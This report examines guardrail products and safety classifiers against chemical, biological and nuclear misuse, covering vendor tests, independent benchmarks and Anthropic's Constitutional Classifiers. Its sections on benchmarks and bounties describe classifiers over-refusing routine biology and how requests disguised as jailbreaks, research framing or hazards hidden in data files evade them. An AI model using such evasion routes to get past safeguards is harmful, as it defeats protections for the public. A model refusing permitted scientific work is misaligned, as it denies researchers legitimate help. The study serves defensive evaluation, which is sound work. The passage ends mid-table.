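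These results are alarming but hard to interpret. Alice doesn't name the models or explain how it decided that a response was unsafe. An unsafe answer might have repeated what is in any nuclear physics textbook or given real help with a weapon, and only the second matters much for mass casualties. Alice also sells the remedy, and the article ends by inviting readers to talk to its experts. Both models are now more than a year old. The test is better evidence that Alice can write questions on these subjects than that either model was dangerous.

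Johnston's article for Alice addresses companies that are "planning to deploy AI systems", and mentions health care, finance, education and defence. It recommends two products. WonderBuild attacks an AI application before launch to find its weaknesses, and WonderFence checks prompts and responses while people use the application. Alice is therefore selling WonderFence to deployers as a guardrail product, and CBRN risk is one of the reasons it gives them to buy it.

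This is slight evidence against the idea that deployers will never pay for such protection, since a vendor probably wouldn't advertise a feature it thought no customer wanted. But fear of weapons may only get customers' attention, and the same product has other benefits. Johnston also says that WonderFence adjusts responses to a company's "unique brand requirements". In July 2026 Alice published a paper about the "hidden liability" created by customer-service agents, which is a much more familiar worry for deployers.

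Johnston gives no results for WonderFence, either. The test measured how two models responded to dangerous questions, not how many of those questions WonderFence would have blocked or how many harmless questions from a virologist it would have blocked too.

### What an AI developer might buy

AI developers have stronger reasons than banks to care about CBRN questions, and Alice also works with some of them. Its website announces a partnership with Inflection AI and AI21 to improve the safety of Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of models. The partnership may involve little or no payment, and the announcement's headline doesn't mention weapons.

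Other firms work more directly for developers. Irregular tests new models, mainly for their ability to help with cyberattacks. Gray Swan runs public contests to jailbreak models and also sells guardrail software to deployers.

An AI developer can buy three quite different things from such firms. Each contributes to protection against misuse in its own way:

- **Testing.** The vendor tries to get dangerous answers from a model and reports what it found. The developer then has to fix the problems itself. Demand comes with each new model, so a developer that releases models often will buy often.
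- **Training data.** The vendor supplies examples of dangerous and harmless requests with the correct labels. The developer uses them to train its own model or classifier, and may not need to buy them again for some time.
- **A classifier in operation.** The vendor's software checks real messages and flags dangerous ones. The developer pays for as long as it runs, and probably pays more as traffic grows.

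Only the classifier itself keeps a dangerous answer from reaching a user. Training data can make it possible to build a classifier, and testing can improve it, but a developer that paid for a thorough test and ignored the results would be no safer than before. Revenue from testing is therefore not a measure of revenue from protection.

Large developers also have reasons to build the classifier themselves. It has to check an enormous number of messages very quickly, and many of them are private. It works better if the people who run it can change the main model at the same time, and the developer may not want outsiders to know exactly what the classifier blocks. OpenAI built Safety Reasoner for its own use, and Anthropic built the classifiers for Fable 5. Smaller developers may decide differently because they have fewer specialists and less traffic to spread the cost over.

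Testing is easier to buy from outside. Governments and customers trust an independent tester's findings more than the developer's own, and experts in virology or nuclear materials may be too scarce for every developer to hire a full team. Training data falls between the two. A vendor can write it without seeing any user's messages, but the developer has to trust the vendor's experts to distinguish dangerous content from harmless content.

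### A market, or a few safety budgets

On an optimistic view, these sales show that protection against catastrophic misuse has become a product with paying customers. Developers could do all the work in-house, so when they buy some of it, they have judged that a specialist does it better or more cheaply. A vendor can also sell the same work to several developers. If a set of biological test questions cost $2 million to write, five developers could share it for $400,000 each, plus the vendor's profit, instead of each spending $2 million. Competition among vendors might also improve the tests and lower their price, as it does for other technical services.

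On a less hopeful view, a few developers spend part of their safety budgets on contractors but still decide for themselves whether to protect the public. If one of five equal customers stopped buying, the vendor would lose a fifth of its revenue and couldn't easily replace it, because few companies train the most capable models. Developers would also choose how hard the tests should be, and a vendor that depends on them has some reason to avoid results that repeatedly delay launches.

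The two views imply different outcomes for a vendor when a developer loses interest. In an ordinary market, other buyers would keep the vendor in business, just as Lakera could lose one bank and sell to another. If the money comes from a few developers' safety budgets, the vendor's revenue will depend on those developers' policies and on what governments ask of them.

The second view fits the evidence better. The vendors that were acquired for large, well-documented sums sold many companies protection against data leaks and prompt injection. For CBRN work, one vendor has a test and an advertisement, but there is no published revenue, and no named customer says it paid for protection against CBRN misuse. The largest developers also have strong reasons to run their own classifiers. This doesn't prove that the market is tiny, because such contracts are often confidential and a developer may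 not want to reveal which weaknesses it asked someone to look for.

Even a few AI developers' safety budgets can fund work that later reaches a wider market. A vendor that has hired experts and written test questions for a developer can reuse what it learned in a guardrail product for hospitals or universities, at a much lower cost than starting from nothing. Alice already offers both testing and guardrails, so it could do this. Deployers would still need a reason to want the weapons checks, and an insurer could give them one by asking about the checks before offering cover.

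## Independent tests of safety classifiers, from everyday harms to biological threats

Most accuracy figures that vendors publish come from their own tests, few of which cover weapons. Since 2025, outside researchers have run many of the products on the same prompts. The best free classifiers now catch nearly every plain request for help with a weapon of mass destruction. But when biologists hid the danger in data attached to an ordinary-looking request, the classifiers did little better than random flagging, and some did worse.

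### BELLS: products that missed plain requests

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, published a comparison called BELLS in July 2025. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five guardrail products: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Protect AI's LLM Guard, WhyLabs' LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. It compared them with six general language models that had no special training for the job. Each general model got only an instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

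BELLS had 330 harmless prompts, 330 borderline ones and 330 harmful ones. The harmful prompts covered 11 categories, including CBRN, with 30 prompts in each. The researchers also used known jailbreak methods to make more than 5,000 disguised versions. They combined three rates into one score:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}D_{\text{disguised}} + \tfrac{1}{4}D_{\text{plain}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-F)$$

$D$ is the share of harmful prompts that a system detects, and $F$ is its false-positive rate on plain harmless prompts. A system that flagged every prompt, or none, would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best product, NeMo, scored 0.820. It sends the prompt to an older general model, GPT-3.5, with more elaborate instructions. Prompt Guard scored lowest, at 0.646.

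Results varied more on plain CBRN prompts. NeMo and the six general models each caught all 30. Llama Guard 4, which the researchers tested only on plain prompts, caught 21. Lakera caught 19, LangKit caught 6, and LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none.

LLM Guard caught about 80% of disguised harmful requests but fewer than 1% of plain ones. (The paper's main table seems to have these two column headings swapped, judging by its figures for each category.) It was evidently detecting the form of a jailbreak rather than the harmful subject. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard focus on jailbreaks, so their near-zero scores on plain requests don't show that they failed at their main task. But a deployer that relied on either one to screen for dangerous content had almost no protection against plainly worded requests.

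Because the sample had only thirty prompts, Llama Guard 4's true detection rate on such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. GPT-4 had an advantage because the researchers used it for the first round of labelling.

Mariaccia and colleagues found that general models often answered requests that the same models classified as harmful when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time, which is a good reason to run a separate check even on a capable model.

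### BELLS-O: the specialised classifiers catch up

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, covers 33 systems from 17 developers and also measures speed and cost. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work with a grant, so public money helped to pay for information that buyers of these products need.

Their main test of content moderation has 1,400 prompts: 100 for each of 11 harm categories and 300 harmless ones. None are borderline cases. People wrote some of the prompts, others came from public datasets, and a language model generated the rest.

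The generated prompts showed how easily a test can inflate a product's score. In the first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97% and won by a wide margin. Another Mistral model had written the prompts, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that the winner was picking up traces of that model's style. When they had a different model reword the prompts, the winner's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

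Qwen3Guard, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the top specialised classifier in the final results. Its 8-billion-parameter version caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless ones. When checking responses, the leading systems caught between 94% and 96% of harmful ones. The differences between specialised and general systems in the leading groups weren't statistically significant.

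The specialised systems were about five times as fast. An earlier abstract by Waibl and colleagues, covering 28 systems, had described them as 5 to 10 times faster and about 10 times cheaper. The full paper drops the general claim about cost, because cost depends mainly on how a deployer runs the model. Checking 1,000 prompts with Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents when the processor handled them one at a time, but only 0.4 cents in large batches. Renting gpt-oss-120b from a host for the same work cost about 6 cents. A busy platform would therefore save money by running its own classifier, while a small one might do better to rent a general model.

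The products that deployers can download or rent varied a great deal:

| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught, all categories | CBRN prompts caught | CBRN responses caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 95% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Lakera Guard | 90% | 98% | 100% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 89% | 97% | 98% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74% | 88% | 84% | 2% |
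| Llama Guard 4 | 70% | 77% | 95% | 2% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 53% | 51% | – | 2% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 18% | 58% | 22% | 0% |

Prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats were among the easiest to catch. The 24 systems caught 90.5% of them on average, compared with 65.7% of prompts about plagiarism, faked credentials and spam. The paper's CBRN example is a direct request for instructions on making a deadly biological weapon, which a classifier can flag without any knowledge of biology. OpenAI's moderation service has no CBRN category but still caught 88% of the CBRN prompts.

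Azure's figures come from a single run, and Waibl and colleagues call them indicative, but they closely follow Microsoft's four categories. The service caught 90% of hate speech, 93% of sexual content and 90% of self-harm prompts, but only 7% of prompts about hacking and malware. It caught 51% of plain requests for CBRN weapons. A buyer who chose a different severity threshold would get different results.

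ShieldGemma's low total probably reflects how the test used it. The model checks prompts against one policy at a time, and it caught 52% of prompts about physical harm but only 3% of hate speech, even though Google trained it to recognise hate speech. That could be because the test asked it only about "dangerous content". Even so, catching 58% of CBRN prompts is poor. A ShieldGemma model did much better in Mistral's test, where the question named weapons of mass destruction.

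Lakera's CBRN result rose from 63% in BELLS to 98% in BELLS-O. The two tests used different prompts, so the product may not have improved that much. In BELLS-O, it flagged one in five ordinary harmless prompts. Each category has 100 prompts, so differences of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance.

### Disguised requests and planted instructions

General models did better on jailbreaks than specialized products. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of disguised harmful requests, more than any other system, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones. Every product made specifically to detect jailbreaks flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests.

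How much this matters depends on the deployer. A bank could treat any jailbreak as abuse and block it, because few of its customers would put a harmless question inside an elaborate role-play. A service for novelists couldn't do the same, because its users may write elaborate role-plays for harmless reasons.

Seventeen of the 19 systems caught less than half of the harmful requests that used one visual disguise. The other two caught at least half but also flagged most harmless requests in the same format. These rates pool all subjects, so they don't show whether disguised weapons requests are easier or harder to catch than the rest.

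Specialised products beat general models most clearly on prompt injection, the threat that guardrail startups mostly sell protection against. PIGuard, a free detector, caught 92.1% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Lakera caught 95.6% but flagged 14.4% of harmless text, a far higher rate than the company had claimed. The test used Lakera's default policy, and a customer might get better results with settings chosen for its own traffic. No general model caught more than 69.2%, though their instructions were about harm and didn't mention injection.

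### Prompts that a classifier hasn't seen

A classifier can score well on a public dataset because it has learned to recognise harm or because its developer trained it on the same prompts. To distinguish between these explanations, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten free classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones.

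Qwen3Guard correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and the larger of two ShieldGemma models fell from 57.5% to 29.7%. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models fell only 6.5 points, but it had correctly classified just 56.2% of the public prompts.

Part of the fall comes from the mix of prompts. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, and a permissive classifier gets harmless prompts right by letting them through. The larger Llama Guard 3 model's score dropped from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups. By the same arithmetic, Qwen3Guard caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts but only about 30% of the harmful new ones.

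The new prompts also differed in kind, with most presenting a harmful request as ordinary business or research. In one, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the company's vendor database. A fraudster or a real vendor might well ask that, and a classifier that sees only the one message can't tell which of them sent it.

BELLS-O helps show how much of the 57-point fall in Young's test came from new wording alone. It includes 300 harmful prompts that people wrote by hand, which were new but blunt. Qwen3Guard caught 91.0% of these, compared with 97.9% of the harmful prompts from public datasets. The gap is only about 7 points, so most of the fall in Young's test probably came from the innocent framing. Llama Guard 4 was much more sensitive to where the prompts came from, catching 80.6% of the public ones and 52.0% of the handwritten ones.

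Young also found that two classifiers sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron classifier did this in 13.6% of its responses and a Granite Guardian model in 11.1%. A deployer's software would normally discard these answers, but it would then have no classification of the request.

There were only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and hardly any of the prompts concerned CBRN weapons. But the classifiers together misclassified 77% of the prompts framed as research, and someone seeking a weapon has good reason to pose as a researcher.

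### Biology tasks with a hidden hazard

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) goes further in disguising threats by putting the hazard in an attached file. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks for AI agents that do biological research. In the 46 threat tasks, the text looks like normal laboratory work and avoids alarming words. One asks for help producing a protein, and the agent must examine the file to learn that it is a toxin. The other 61 tasks are routine analyses taken from published research. Many of these do contain alarming words, since research on an antivenom, for example, has to mention the venom.

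The researchers tested 16 systems, each combining an AI model with the software that lets it work as an agent. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the threats. Most refused routine tasks at least as often as threats. Systems that refused more of the routine tasks also tended to refuse more of the threats, with a correlation of 0.91.

Most refusals came from the AI developer's own filter, which can block a request before the model has looked at the data. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to words. They don't claim that an ideal system would accept every routine task, since published methods can also be misused. They leave each developer to decide how strict to be.

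Models sometimes found hazards they otherwise missed when they could reason about a task first. When asked to judge the tasks instead of carrying them out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the threats, up from 13%. These figures are preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests first. *ABC-Bench* (2026) provides stronger evidence that some models can recognize a task's purpose even when the wording conceals it. Several OpenAI and Anthropic models refused every sample of one such biology task, while open-weights models and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely refused.

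### Six classifiers on 73 tasks

An AI developer's filter combines several safeguards, and an outsider can't tell which of them blocked a request. In August 2026, a few days after Mistral released Shieldstral, LatchBio therefore tested six free classifiers on their own. The company, which makes software for biologists and had co-written BioSecBench-Refusal, used 33 of the threat tasks and 40 of the routine ones. The test worked as follows:

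1. LatchBio pasted each task's data file into the prompt, because a classifier can't open attachments.
2. It gave Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, which apply a written policy, a short policy on biological weapons. The other four used their built-in categories.
3. It ran each classifier three times on every task and took the majority verdict.

| Classifier | Threats caught | Routine tasks refused |
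|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% (22 of 40) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% (8 of 33) | 28% (11 of 40) |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 24% | More than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Qwen3Guard refused 14 of the routine tasks and WildGuard refused 11.

A program that flagged tasks at random would flag the same share of threats as of routine tasks. Of the four classifiers in the table, only Llama Guard 4 did better, flagging a share of threats 21 percentage points higher than its share of routine tasks. With so few tasks, that gap could be partly chance, and it would help little in practice. By these figures, a task that Llama Guard 4 flags is only about 1.4 times as likely to be a threat as an unchecked task. If one biology request in a thousand were a threat, about one flag in 700 would be correct.

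Shieldstral gave the threats a lower average score (0.005) than the routine tasks (0.072), although a higher score means a more likely violation. It scored a randomly chosen threat above a randomly chosen routine task only 41% of the time, and moving the threshold can't fix that ordering.

The classifiers seemed to react to the names of diseases. Five of the six refused a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes, a study of a virus that causes meningitis, and a genetic toolkit for *Salmonella*. Four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola.

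gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, which gives some idea of what went wrong. It used the term "dual-use", meaning work with both peaceful and harmful applications, in most of its runs, so it was thinking about the right subject. But in 84% of its runs on threats it talked itself into a harmless reading. In one case it accepted that a genetic construct was for improving crops and never checked the sequence. When it did catch a threat, its reasoning was more than twice as long as when it missed one. On routine tasks, the longer reasoning went with the wrong answers.

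### When the verdict is right and the category is wrong

Llama Guard 4's category for indiscriminate weapons, S9, should have covered all the threats. LatchBio found that the model applied S9 34 times to routine work, including vaccine research for Ebola and mpox, and 3 times to threats. These counts probably include all three runs of each task. When Llama Guard caught a real threat, it was usually under S14, the category for attempts to abuse a program that runs code. LatchBio guesses that the model misclassified a script or sequence file in the prompt as an attack on the computer.

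The category matters because deployers act on it. If a drug company's chatbot can't run code, the company might remove S14 from the list. It would then lose most of the detections that make up the 76% and keep the false alarms about vaccines. If it instead kept both categories, it might send S9 flags to its biosafety officer and S14 flags to its IT department. The officer would then get the false alarms about vaccines, while the IT staff would get most of the correct detections and close them after finding no attack on their systems.

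If detection depends on the presence of a file, the classifier might miss the same dangerous request when it is described in words, and might flag a harmless request because it came with a script. The 76% figure is therefore weak evidence that Llama Guard 4 would catch threats in any other format.

### How much weight LatchBio's test can bear

LatchBio, which published the test on its own blog, has an interest in the outcome. Its customers are biologists, and refusals interfere with their work, so the company gains if readers conclude that filters do more harm than good. Access to most of the tasks is restricted to prevent misuse, which is sensible but makes the result harder for others to check.

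LatchBio's written policy may have worsened the results of the two classifiers that used it. The policy has about 55 words and no examples, far less than OpenAI recommends. Under it, defensive work is safe only if it gives no meaningful help towards a weapon. gpt-oss-safeguard cited this condition when it refused the malaria project, so the policy may have partly caused that mistake. LatchBio tried only one wording. A better one would probably reduce the false alarms, but it wouldn't enable a classifier to recognise a toxin from its sequence.

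Most of these classifiers learned from conversations and were never trained to read genetic data. WildGuard sometimes broke down and repeated meaningless phrases or made-up sequences. One could fairly object that LatchBio tested text classifiers on a job for specialised screening software, since even a biologist would identify an unknown sequence by searching a database, not by eye. LatchBio acknowledges that the tasks lie outside most of the training data, but replies that AI companies treat biological weapons as a core threat, so their classifiers should be tested on realistic biological threats.

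The test also covers only prompts. A hazard hidden in a prompt may become obvious in the model's answer. In BELLS-O, Llama Guard 4 caught 77% of CBRN prompts but 95% of CBRN responses. Some deployers check both prompts and responses, so they might catch threats that this test counts as missed.

### Plain requests against hidden ones

Three classifiers have complete results on both kinds of test. In the table below, the figures for plain requests come from Waibl and colleagues, and those for biology tasks come from LatchBio. The two groups may have tested different versions of gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron.

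| Classifier | Plain CBRN requests caught | Everyday harmless prompts flagged | Hidden biological threats caught | Routine biology flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 77% | 2% | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 97% | 0% | 24% | 28% |
| Nemotron | 98% | 0.1% | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 caught almost the same share of threats in both tests, but its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 55%, making its flags nearly useless. The other two failed mainly by missing threats. The two classifiers that did best on plain requests did worst on hidden ones, so a buyer can't use a CBRN score from a general test to predict how well a classifier will handle a capable attacker.

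Catching plain requests still has some value. A person with no training in biology may not know how to disguise a question, and AI developers worry about such people because a model could supply the knowledge they lack. The main model will often refuse a blunt request itself, but the BELLS results show that it doesn't do so reliably. A skilled attacker who can prepare a sequence file and describe the work as crop research, however, would get past most of these classifiers, and legitimate scientists would get most of the refusals.

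The tests also affect what vendors have reason to improve. A company choosing a classifier from the BELLS-O results will find several with CBRN scores close to 100%, some of them free, and will sensibly decide between them on speed, cost and false alarms. A vendor that hired biologists to teach its classifier about hidden hazards would gain almost nothing in that comparison, and might do worse if the extra checks slowed the product. The improvement would show up only on tasks like LatchBio's, which few buyers would think to ask about.

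## Constitutional Classifiers: protection against weapons misuse that Anthropic built for its own models

Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers that Anthropic trains to stop its Claude models from helping with CBRN weapons. Anthropic runs them on its customers' traffic and includes them in the price of the model.

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as ways of prompting that reliably get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. A person with no scientific training would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use to them.

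### From a written list to a working filter

Anthropic built the first system, published in early 2025, as follows:

1. It wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training wrote questions for each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
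3. Language models translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. One also invented new attacks to train against.
4. Anthropic added harmless questions from outside contractors, to reduce false alarms.
5. It retrained Claude models on all this to make two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the response as the main model writes it, updates its score at every token, and stops the response once the score passes a threshold.

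This gets around the two obstacles to using ShieldGemma's training method for weapons. The labels come from the constitution, so Anthropic doesn't need experts to judge every example. The process produces dangerous text, but that text can stay inside Anthropic, which already has to guard its unrestricted models.

### The tests of 2025

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it far too strict to sell. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break it, and 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten CBRN questions. No single jailbreak got answers to all ten, even when answers needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best participant got six of the ten, using several jailbreaks.

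A defence that gives an attacker detailed answers six times out of ten may still stop a weapons project, because a weapon takes many steps. If a project had ten independent steps and the attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting all ten would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model and call it illustrative. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker might find a missing step in a textbook.

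Anthropic then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to computing costs. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. The 183 testers never attacked this version. A similar version that covered all CBRN weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

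A public contest in February 2025 produced a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people who passed at least one of the contest's eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants passed all eight, all in the last two days of the seven-day contest, and one of them used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. The contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

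### The successor of January 2026

The first system used separate classifiers for prompts and responses, but some responses look harmless unless they are read with the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each response together with its prompt. It used 50% more compute than the original two.

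To save money, Anthropic then split the work into two stages, much as OpenAI does in biology with Safety Reasoner. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic in the first design, to a more accurate classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check.

The largest saving came from replacing the cheap classifier with a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

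$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. They also average the probe's score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

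In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two raw scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If $z$ is too high, the system blocks the exchange. The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

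The table compares the stages of this work. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing (first generation = 100) | Traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
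| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the paper's exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the rebuilt first generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute Claude Opus 4 uses. The article says refusals fell by 87%, which compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt first generation.

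Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak but no universal one. At the first generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, so the improvement could be partly luck. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. These figures are all Anthropic's own. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes also attacked various versions, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

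A refusal rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000, which most customers would hardly notice. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, ten of them from people seeking a mass-casualty weapon, the system would block about 5,000 requests, at most ten of them correctly. Scientists probably face a disproportionate share of the mistaken blocks, since Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 version's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. Anthropic lets some users work without these classifiers after manually checking their organisation and its security.

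### Who pays for it

Anthropic initially pays for the computing, staff and prizes. In 2025 it said it did so because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, company rules that let it release a model with dangerous capabilities only if safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Customer demand played no visible part. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Claude Opus 4 came with classifiers against weapons requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under a lower tier of the rules. The same customer might have used both models, but Opus 4 got the stronger protection because Anthropic thought it might be more dangerous.

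Customers then pay for the classifiers through the price of the model, whether or not they care about weapons. The 2025 system added $23.70 to every $100 of computing, and its successor adds about $1. The lower cost makes the protection much easier to sustain, because a rival could have saved almost a fifth of its total computing bill by leaving out the 2025 classifiers but would save only about 1% by leaving out the new ones.

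Governments can also make classifiers a condition of selling a model. Export controls had stopped Anthropic from selling Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, to foreign companies. CyberScoop reports that both models became available again under an agreement with the US Commerce Department that included new guardrails and classifiers against jailbreaks. A classifier then pays for itself by making sales possible, even if no customer wants it.

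When Anthropic consulted customers about safeguards, they mostly wanted control over their data. With Fable 5, Anthropic had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days, because some misuse shows up only across many sessions and accounts. Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. In September 2026, Anthropic therefore announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scans it for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological or cyberattack capabilities. This monitoring is separate from the classifiers that block responses.

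More than 100 companies helped with the design, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It lists concerns about who stores the data, who reviews the flags and whether the monitoring meets regulators' standards, but none about catching more weapons requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so other customers may feel differently. Still, the design process gave these companies a good opportunity to ask for protection against catastrophic misuse if they wanted to pay for it.

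Anthropic charges nothing for the new system, and its model prices stay the same. Customers pay their cloud provider for any storage they use. They can have their own staff, rather than Anthropic's, review the flags. This suits a bank's privacy rules but may weaken protection against biological misuse, since a bank's security team probably includes no biologists. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

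### Why deployers can't buy it separately

Anthropic doesn't seem to sell or license its weapons classifiers to other companies, although it could have undisclosed contracts. Similarly, OpenAI left its biology classifiers and taxonomy out of the gpt-oss-safeguard release.

The closest thing to a transfer is a classifier for nuclear weapons queries. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes how Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. After a year of testing Claude, the agency drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon, and Anthropic used the list to train and test the classifier. In a test, the classifier caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Anthropic said it would share the approach through the Frontier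 Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

In this case a government agency supplied what was scarcest, knowledge of what to look for, and the plan was to share the method with AI developers rather than sell it. A hospital or software company that wanted a nuclear filter would still have no obvious place to buy this one.

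Anthropic has practical reasons not to sell its classifiers. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a probe trained on Claude would be useless on Llama. The larger classifier takes only text as input and would be easier to move to another company's service. But a buyer who could test it without limit could search for what it misses. Sharma and colleagues had already withheld some details of the first system for security.

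### Spillover in both directions

Commercial moderation contributed methods to Anthropic's weapons safeguards. Sharma and colleagues cite OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails as earlier work on classifiers, and note that OpenAI's team also used synthetic training data. These citations don't prove that Anthropic borrowed anything, but retraining a language model to act as a classifier was an established technique by then. Llama Guard 4 was already classifying responses together with their prompts in April 2025, months before Anthropic published its exchange classifier.

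Ordinary sales of AI models probably helped more than sales of moderation software. Anthropic makes its classifiers from the Haiku models it develops for paying customers. When Cunningham and colleagues moved the second-stage classifier to a newer Haiku, it needed about a third as much computing, partly because of other improvements made at the same time. A business that had nothing to do with weapons had therefore already paid to develop the better small model. Staff also overlap, because one Safeguards team handles policy, enforcement, product work and threat intelligence.

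Methods from developers' internal tools have also moved into products such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral. Anthropic has published how it trains its classifiers, so a guardrail vendor could write a constitution about fraud or self-harm and train a filter the same way. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards monitors for stolen credentials as well as biological misuse, so a bank has an everyday security reason to value a system that Anthropic also needs for catastrophic risks.

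Almost none of the weapons knowledge has reached other vendors. Anthropic has published example constitutions, but releasing the NNSA's indicators or the harmful training examples would be risky. A vendor that copied the method would have to find its own weapons experts. Many vendors couldn't copy the probe either. A guardrail product placed between a deployer and someone else's hosted model has access only to text, so it would have to run a separate classifier, which would cost much more.

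### What is left for deployers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards against biological misuse into five groups. It says that both frontier model developers and the companies that build on their models can apply technical safeguards, but it doesn't specify which safeguards each can apply. That depends mostly on who controls the model, as the last column shows.

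| Group | Examples | Who is in a position to act |
|---|---|---|
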